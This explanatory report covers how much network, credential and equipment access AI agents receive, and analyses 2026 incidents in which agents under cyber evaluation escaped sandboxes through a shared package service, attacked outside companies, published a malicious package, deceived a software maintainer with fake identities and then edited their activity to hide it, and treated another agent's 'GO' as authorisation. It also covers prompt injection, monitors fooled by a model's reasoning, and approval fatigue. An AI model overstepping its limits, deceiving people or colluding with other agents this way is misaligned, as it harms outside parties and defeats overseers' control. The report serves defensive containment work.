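# How much access to give AI agents: networks, credentials and physical equipment from testing to deployment

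## What an AI agent is given access to, and how access is limited

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions, often many in a row. A chatbot can draft an email, while an agent can also send it, look up the recipient in a customer database and change the record. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for comment from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools.

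What an AI agent can accomplish or damage depends on its access: the networks it can reach, the passwords and keys it holds, and the physical equipment it can operate. Computer security has dealt with limiting access for ordinary programs since the 1970s. Most of its vocabulary also applies to AI agents, but some of its assumptions do not.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output, usually text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a list of tools, which are functions the model can call to act outside itself, such as running a command or querying a database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the cycle that follows:

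1. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a structured request with the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. Software outside the model runs the operation.
4. The software sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model requests another tool, and the cycle repeats, or it gives a final answer.

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models, and one of its example tools issues refunds.

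Access control happens between the second step and the third. A model can request the deletion of a database, but the software that receives the request can run it, refuse it, or hold it until a person agrees. Even if the software runs the request, the deletion succeeds only if the credential it uses allows it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call this point the tool invocation moment and argue that systems should authorize each action then, instead of relying on one broad grant at the start.

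A tool's design can also limit access. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, a refund tool can leave out the order number because the application supplies the order under discussion. OpenAI recommends this to make tool calls accurate, but it also means that a mistaken or manipulated model can't refund somebody else's order.

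### Networks, credentials and actuators

An AI agent can be given three kinds of access. A network connection determines which other computers the agent can reach. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act there. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical change, such as a valve, motor or robot arm. NIST's request covers all three, with questions about agents' interactions with web services, authentication mechanisms and machinery.

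Network connections, credentials and actuators carry different risks. An open network connection lets data out and strangers' text in, and even an agent with no credentials can use it to probe badly protected systems. The risk from a credential depends on what it unlocks. An agent with an administrator's key and a connection to a single database can erase that database. An agent that controls actuators can damage equipment, for example by burning out a pump, and a backup can't undo that damage.

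An agent's permissions can also combine to allow more than each does alone. Microsoft's security guidance on agents describes one with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Anthropic (2026), replying to NIST's request, gives two more examples. An agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage. Neither agent exceeds its permissions, so reviewing them one by one would understate what it can do.

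### What a grant specifies

An agent's permission scope is the set of actions it may take, on which objects, for how long and with whose approval. Whether anyone can undo the action matters as much as any of these. For an agent that handles customer accounts, the choices might look like this:

| Dimension | Narrower | Wider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Read a record | Change, export or delete it |
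| Objects | One customer's record | The whole database |
| Duration | Until the task ends | Until somebody revokes it |
| Reversibility | Edits that keep the old version | Permanent deletion |
| Approval | A person confirms each refund | The agent issues refunds alone |

Read access is less risky than write access, but an agent that can read confidential files and send messages can leak the files. Anything the agent reads may also contain instructions from an attacker.

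An agent's permissions tend to grow over time. In Microsoft's account, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first use only requires reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants broader permissions than it intended and moves on. Microsoft recommends a minimal standing role, with extra permissions that expire when the piece of work ends, and warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

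Unlike the other items in the table, reversibility depends on more than the permissions granted. An agent with permission to delete data can cause a disaster if there is no tested backup, but only a nuisance if there is one.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard rule for setting a scope is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this rule, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason they gave was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

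Two of the other principles matter for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until somebody grants it. A flaw in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block legitimate requests, which people notice quickly, while a flaw in a mechanism that lists forbidden things tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, without relying on an old answer that may be out of date.

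Saltzer and Schroeder described the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and identified changing permissions while programs run as the hard part. To find out whether a user can open a file, one must also check whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. The same question arises for an agent that can edit its own configuration. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand tell organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

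Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, and a second classic problem concerns whose authority it uses. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

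The code that wrote the output had been correct until the company added the licence. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from its own licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

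The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance describes a similar hypothetical case. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider who is not in the IT group asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, though the insider's would not.

### Why agents strain both rules

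A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anybody installs it, and an outsider can compare the list with the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has neither a fixed purpose nor fixed code to compare. In its example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment saying the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. That scope is easy to state, but only after the user has typed the request.

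Next the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, but it finds that issue 745 depends on another issue, which a good summary would also cover. Nobody could have listed that second issue in advance. The system could wipe the agent's working memory and compute new permissions, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. Or it could keep the memory and choose new permissions while the memory contains text from outside, but Christodorescu and colleagues leave open how to do that safely. It would be easier to grant enough access for any task the user might plausibly set, but that abandons least privilege. Experiments on enforcing least privilege for agents are largely attempts to avoid granting such broad access.

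AI agents make the confused deputy problem worse. Surapani and colleagues note that the model that chooses an action, the user who wanted the task done, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. Hardy's compiler took only a file name from its user, but an agent takes instructions in ordinary language and may treat other text it reads as instructions too.

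Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows their instructions. The text might be in a web page, an email or a tool's output, where the user never sees it. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, because the agent follows the planted instructions with the user's authority.

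Training models to ignore instructions they find during a task would break useful behaviour, because agents also need to act on some outside text, such as a tool's documentation or the note linking issue 745 to another issue. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish attacks from helpful instructions by where an instruction came from and how much it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably establish its origin. They add that if a model refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1% it accepts.

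Respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that fundamental security principles still apply to AI agents but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

### Sandboxes, approval prompts and deployment stages

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems the software inside can reach. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement, so if the sandbox has no gaps, they still hold when the model makes a mistake or a prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic observes that strict limits also let an agent work more freely inside the sandbox.

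With an approval prompt, a person must allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. This lets an organisation give the agent a powerful tool and still block particular uses of it. But Anthropic warns that when a session involves hundreds of actions, people fall into the habit of clicking "yes". Some products therefore use automatic review, in which a second AI model allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person.

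An agent's deployment stages are, in order, testing, internal use at the company that built or bought it, a pilot with a limited group, and general use. The agent may be given control of physical or critical systems at any of the later stages, with separate limits on that control. Anthropic released its browser agent first to about a thousand subscribers and added safeguards before opening it to all paying users. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance likewise recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases, and cutting them back after failures. The proposed rules differ on what evidence should justify each step.

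### Why access matters apart from reliability

Reliability alone doesn't make broad access safe, because the harm from an agent's failure also depends on what the agent has access to. Anthropic's reply to NIST gives the example of a model that follows a prompt injection. The failure is the same whether the model is in a tight sandbox or has broad file access and a store of credentials, but the consequences differ.

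A formula makes the point exact. Let R be the set of harmful actions within the agent's reach. For each action a in R, let p(a) be the probability that the agent takes it during a task, and d(a) the damage if it does. Then

expected loss per task = Σ p(a) × d(a), summed over every a in R.

Better models and better training lower p. Limits on access remove actions from R, and backups or working copies lower d. The most damage that any action in R could do is the agent's reachable damage, which security engineers call the blast radius.

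In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month and makes a destructive error once in 100,000 tasks, an average of 0.1 errors a month. If each error destroys data worth $2 million, the expected loss is 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a month. If the same agent, with the same error rate, works on a copy that costs $500 to restore, the expected loss is 0.1 × $500 = $50 a month.

Going from $200,000 to $50 through reliability alone would require an error rate 4,000 times lower, or one in 400 million tasks. Nobody could verify that rate at this scale. Even showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without a destructive error, or 30 months of work. The company can check much sooner whether the agent holds a credential for the original data.

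The arithmetic makes both cases look somewhat better than they are. An average loss of $200,000 a month means no loss in most months and a $2 million loss in roughly one month out of ten, which a small company might not survive. The $50 figure assumes that the copy is truly separate and that work done on a copy is still useful, but someone eventually has to apply the result to the real data. And p is a stable error rate only for accidents. Attackers prefer targets that offer them more, and Anthropic expects attacks on agents to grow as agents gain access to more valuable things, so wider access can raise p as well as d.

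An organisation can restrict an agent's access from the outset, grant broad access and supervise its use, or start with narrow access and widen it as evidence comes in. Restriction rules out some tasks, and supervision may take as much work as doing the job if a person must approve every step. Which approach prevents serious damage in practice, and at which stage?

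## Internet access during testing: incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026

Testing is the first stage at which someone has to decide how much access an agent gets. Strict limits should cause the least disruption then, because no customer is waiting for the agent's work. But in 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside organisations' systems. Agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, tried to attack real people and a real software project.

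The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The agent attacks a target the testers have set up and usually has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, to prove it succeeded. Testers switch off the filters that would block such work in a public product so that they can measure the most the model can do. Without those filters, preventing harm depends mostly on limiting the agent's access.

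OpenAI had blocked internet access during testing but left one internal service reachable. Anthropic's tests had internet access, although the company believed they did not. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed access.

### OpenAI: a closed internet and one shared service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a particular piece of software. Every agent had its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. But the agents needed to install software packages, so they were allowed to reach Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. Many sandboxes used the same copy of Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet.

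According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to get online and to leave messages for one another. They found credentials that strangers had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later established that the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

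The network limit failed at Artifactory, a service that the sandbox could reach and that could itself reach the internet. A sandbox connected to such a service stays closed only as long as the service has no flaw that the agent can find. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident. An accurate list of what the agents could reach would also have included everything Artifactory could reach.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic grader worked. They could already produce the flags, but they expected the grader to reject flags obtained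 the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though it described them as often unreliable. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had restricted the review to the days around the attack. The review did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned fixes.

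The task instructions were about the target software, and some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. A few refused to take part. One agent held back because nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. It wrote in its reasoning, "GO authorization arrived!", though no person had approved the attack. An agent that accepts another agent's word as permission has a new form of the confused deputy problem, because it cannot tell who has the authority to approve its actions.

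Besides the filters, OpenAI had left out two protections that its customers get: standing instructions to the model to stay within bounds, and automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in the incident.

### Anthropic: an open internet that the testers thought was closed

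OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. All three incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The usual filters and monitoring were off, although the models had been through their normal safety training.

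In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database.

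In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection by checking for it before the first run, which is far easier than predicting how a model will behave. The false statement in the prompt made the open connection more dangerous, because it gave Claude a reason to treat every real system it found as part of the exercise.

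Meta reported a similar accident, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* summarises. Meta said that a testing error gave one of its models internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

### AISI: an open internet by choice

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a sandbox separated the agents from the institute's own systems, but AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also disabled the developers' filters. AISI instructed the agents to solve the challenge but did not instruct them to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for attacks. It had not thought models with safety training needed such instructions.

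In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are unreliable because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted prompt injections, which are text meant to manipulate other AI systems.

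AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that several attempts came close to succeeding and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

No agent tried to escape AISI's sandbox or attack its systems. The sandbox protected AISI as intended, but nothing in the test protected the software project's maintainers, whom the agents could reach over an open connection.

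AISI's 10 runs in 122 and Anthropic's six in 141,006 don't show that Claude behaved far better in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did, while every agent in AISI's test had internet access from the start.

### How long detection took and what ended the activity

| Tester | Outside activity began | Testers noticed | How they noticed |
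| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
| Anthropic | January, in the earliest incident | Late July, and August for the January incident | A search of old transcripts |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual outgoing traffic |

The eleven days in OpenAI's row understate the delay. Its agents first got online through Artifactory on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were online again the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which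 summarises OpenAI's technical report, the company missed or failed to act on several signals.

The attack on Hugging Face was over by the time OpenAI noticed on 19 July. It had wound down from 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI compared notes with Hugging Face and realised that its own agents were responsible.

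Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intervened in their incidents either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, and Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session timed out. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The internal research model was the only one that stopped because it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

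AISI did best. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had already been active for about three days, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had not set up monitoring for the test itself.

All of these delays are long compared with how quickly agents act. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A daily review of transcripts would have come too late to prevent many of the harmful actions.

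### Unsolvable tasks

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may have no solution. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Part of this may be due to time spent reasoning rather than difficulty. OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned, and an agent with an impossible task can only keep reasoning. Either way, the testers had given agents a goal they couldn't reach legitimately and no acceptable way to give up.

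Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model also turned to outside systems after they had trouble reaching their intended targets. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led agents to wrongly conclude that the challenge had no solution within its scope. But other AISI agents went outside the scope even though they had the instructions they needed. Solvable tasks would have reduced the number of attacks but not prevented all of them.

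### What the safeguards and the replays showed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In some experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, attempts fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also ran its automatic review on records of the attack and found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

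In the loss formula, the production setup lowers p, the probability of a harmful action, but does not change R, the set of harmful actions within reach. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold reduction could leave some that act harmfully. If the reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would remain, and a single agent had been enough to start the main message board. The remaining agents might have achieved much less without hundreds of collaborators, though the experiments did not test that.

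Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, without context. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 more often wrote that they might be real, but it kept acting against them about as often as before. It always abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

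Reminding Mythos 5 of the task's limits worked only briefly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the harmful step, it stopped in 40%. An instruction in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for blocking internet access, especially in a run that lasts a day.

Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's simulations. In a simulation of a badly configured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

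The newer models may have attacked less because they are more careful, or because they are better at recognising a test. If they recognised the test, a low attack rate in a simulation is little evidence of what they would do to a real company. The replays can't distinguish between these explanations, because every replay is a simulation. Newer models also don't always attack less. On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

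### The dispute over what failed

Observers disagree about which failure mattered most. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but one thing in common: "they weren't being monitored". OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, although it made that estimate knowing what had happened.

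OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the right evaluation and let the run continue. No rule required them to stop it. Monitors can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, and it missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

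Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the decisions of the people who designed the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Her description fits Anthropic's incidents best, since Claude had been told to attack and given false information about where it was, but it fits AISI's less well, because nobody had asked the agent to invent people and deceive a maintainer.

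Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, considers the models' conduct a problem in itself. Agents from several companies chose routes that their operators had not authorised, even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to train this behaviour out of them. AISI had published supporting evidence on 21 July from an analysis of its cyber evaluations, in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability, which suggested to AISI that training methods shape it.

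In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. It changed its mind after the replays, concluding that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a way that favoured continuing. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic also says its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is hard to dispute, and it applies to Meta and AISI too, since an agent without an internet connection can't write to a maintainer. Willison (2026), a software developer, likewise held the tester responsible when he wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". OpenAI's case shows only that isolation has to include the services around the sandbox.

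The models' conduct explains why the attacks happened, but testers need isolation to stop such attacks from reaching anyone. They can't rely on good conduct, because they run these evaluations on models whose conduct they don't yet know. AISI likewise concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

### The case for internet access in tests

AISI had reasons for allowing internet access. Human attackers have it, so a test without it may understate what a criminal could do with the model, and developers who rely on the result may build safeguards that are too weak. Testers also can't predict every software tool an agent will need. Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought that monitoring should have run from the start.

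The incidents also revealed misconduct more severe than anything Anthropic's closed tests before release had indicated. If newer models can recognise a simulation, a test on the real internet may be the only way to observe how they treat real people.

The testers learned from these incidents, but outsiders bore the risk. The maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither had the companies whose databases Claude entered. Some of these outsiders did not know about the risk for months.

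AISI also gave its agents more access than its purposes required. To download tools, they needed only a connection to a list of approved sources, or a local copy of them, not the ability to open accounts, send messages or submit code to strangers' projects. Agents can get through a narrower connection too, as they did with Artifactory, but they have to find a flaw in it first, whereas AISI's agents already had internet access.

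The argument from realism is strongest for tests of how a model treats real people, which are also the tests where a bad result does the most harm. A closed range with prepared tools is usually enough to measure a model's skill at breaking into systems. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment. It now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and is adding two independent layers of network control around such work so that a single flaw is not enough to let a model out. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. After the most severe alerts, like the one on 27 June, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that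 the alarm is false.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cyber evaluations and added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

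- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model itself first tries to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, so that testers can find the flaws.
- Testers confirm that each challenge has a solution.
- A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise watches each run and ends it if the agent leaves that scope.

Prompts must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left the connection open. If the prompt says "You do not have internet access" and the connection is open, the statement is false and gives the model a reason to doubt that what it finds is real.

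Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation that will initially run for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, a broader mandate than it had at OpenAI. AISI also plans a METR review.

AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that AISI also reviewed around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Most importantly, staff must now justify each decision to grant internet access, which used to be standard in AISI's cyber testing.

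The new rule responds to a mistake AISI acknowledges. It had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models, and it says "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." AISI had the information to do so. Its own measurements showed that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and it had published its findings on cheating four days before the attacks began. The access stayed the same while the agents became much more capable, so the original approval no longer covered the risk. A justification for internet access therefore has to name the model it covers, and testers have to justify access again when a stronger model arrives.

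## Approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic review in coding assistants

A coding assistant on a programmer's computer runs under the programmer's account, so unless something limits it, it can read the same files, use the same saved credentials and reach the same servers as the programmer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has had four ways to decide which actions the agent may take: an approval prompt for each action, rules that users write to skip the prompts, a sandbox, and automatic review.

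The usual danger is an agent that, in trying to help, takes more initiative than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of this from an internal log of misbehaviour. Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database.

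### A prompt for every action

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version of Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, use the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic expected this safeguard to work because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge what it would do.

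Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, a habit known as approval fatigue. They approved about 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of plans, the written proposals Claude can present before starting a task.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Even the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which isn't subject to boredom, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The 39% figure for plans suggests that people read them, but not that they would notice a danger in one, since they may reject a plan because they want a different feature.

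Anthropic decided that approval prompts were unsuitable for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because many office workers can't interpret a shell command. It confined the agent's code to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access little of the real one beyond the folder the user selects.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Claude Code lets users approve some commands in advance. A rule can cover a single command, such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. A broader rule that allows every command starting with `python` permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, read credentials or open a network connection.

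Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule as broad as the Python one, but did not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

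OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that launches Codex with its checks switched off.

Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, and 25% of interactive sessions start in it. Some of those sessions may run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but the company doesn't report what share do. 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The prompts were meant to keep each grant of access small, but many users granted broad, permanent access to avoid them.

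Storing permissions in files created another weakness. A project downloaded from a stranger can include its own Claude Code settings, and until early 2026 some of those settings could run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read those settings only after the user agrees. Claude Code now also ignores a project's settings file if the file would turn on automatic review or switch off the checks.

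### The sandbox and its costs

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for shell commands. The operating system lets a command write only in the working folder. Internet traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved sites. The limits also apply to any script the command starts. Anthropic argues that both limits are needed, because an agent with open internet access could send out the user's private keys, and an agent that could write anywhere could escape the sandbox and get online.

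In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented. But there were fewer prompts because the sandbox limited what commands could reach, which is a better reason than users deciding to stop reviewing commands.

A sandbox can also stop a harmful action that the user has requested. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether actions match the user's request is unlikely to block these, because the user's own prompt asked for them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would reliably have stopped the theft.

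Even so, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and some work needs access that the sandbox is meant to block. *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, lists ordinary tasks that fail when the limits are too strict. For example, the agent can't use the program that holds a developer's login keys, or can't connect to Docker, which runs software in containers. The errors look like unrelated bugs, so developers can spend time on the wrong problem when the fix is usually to loosen the sandbox's limits.

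Docker is especially hard to sandbox because anyone who controls it effectively controls the whole computer. *Docker Sandboxes* (Arrange Act Assert, 2026) describes a developer who left Docker commands outside the sandbox and approved them by prompt. When the agent needed containers for its own work, that was no longer enough, and the developer moved to a heavier setup that ran Claude Code in a small virtual machine with a separate copy of Docker.

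Users may also think a sandbox covers more than it does. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file-editing tools and its connectors to outside services run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine closes that gap but creates other problems. When Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, any failure at startup made it unusable, and Anthropic had to move the agent's main program outside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

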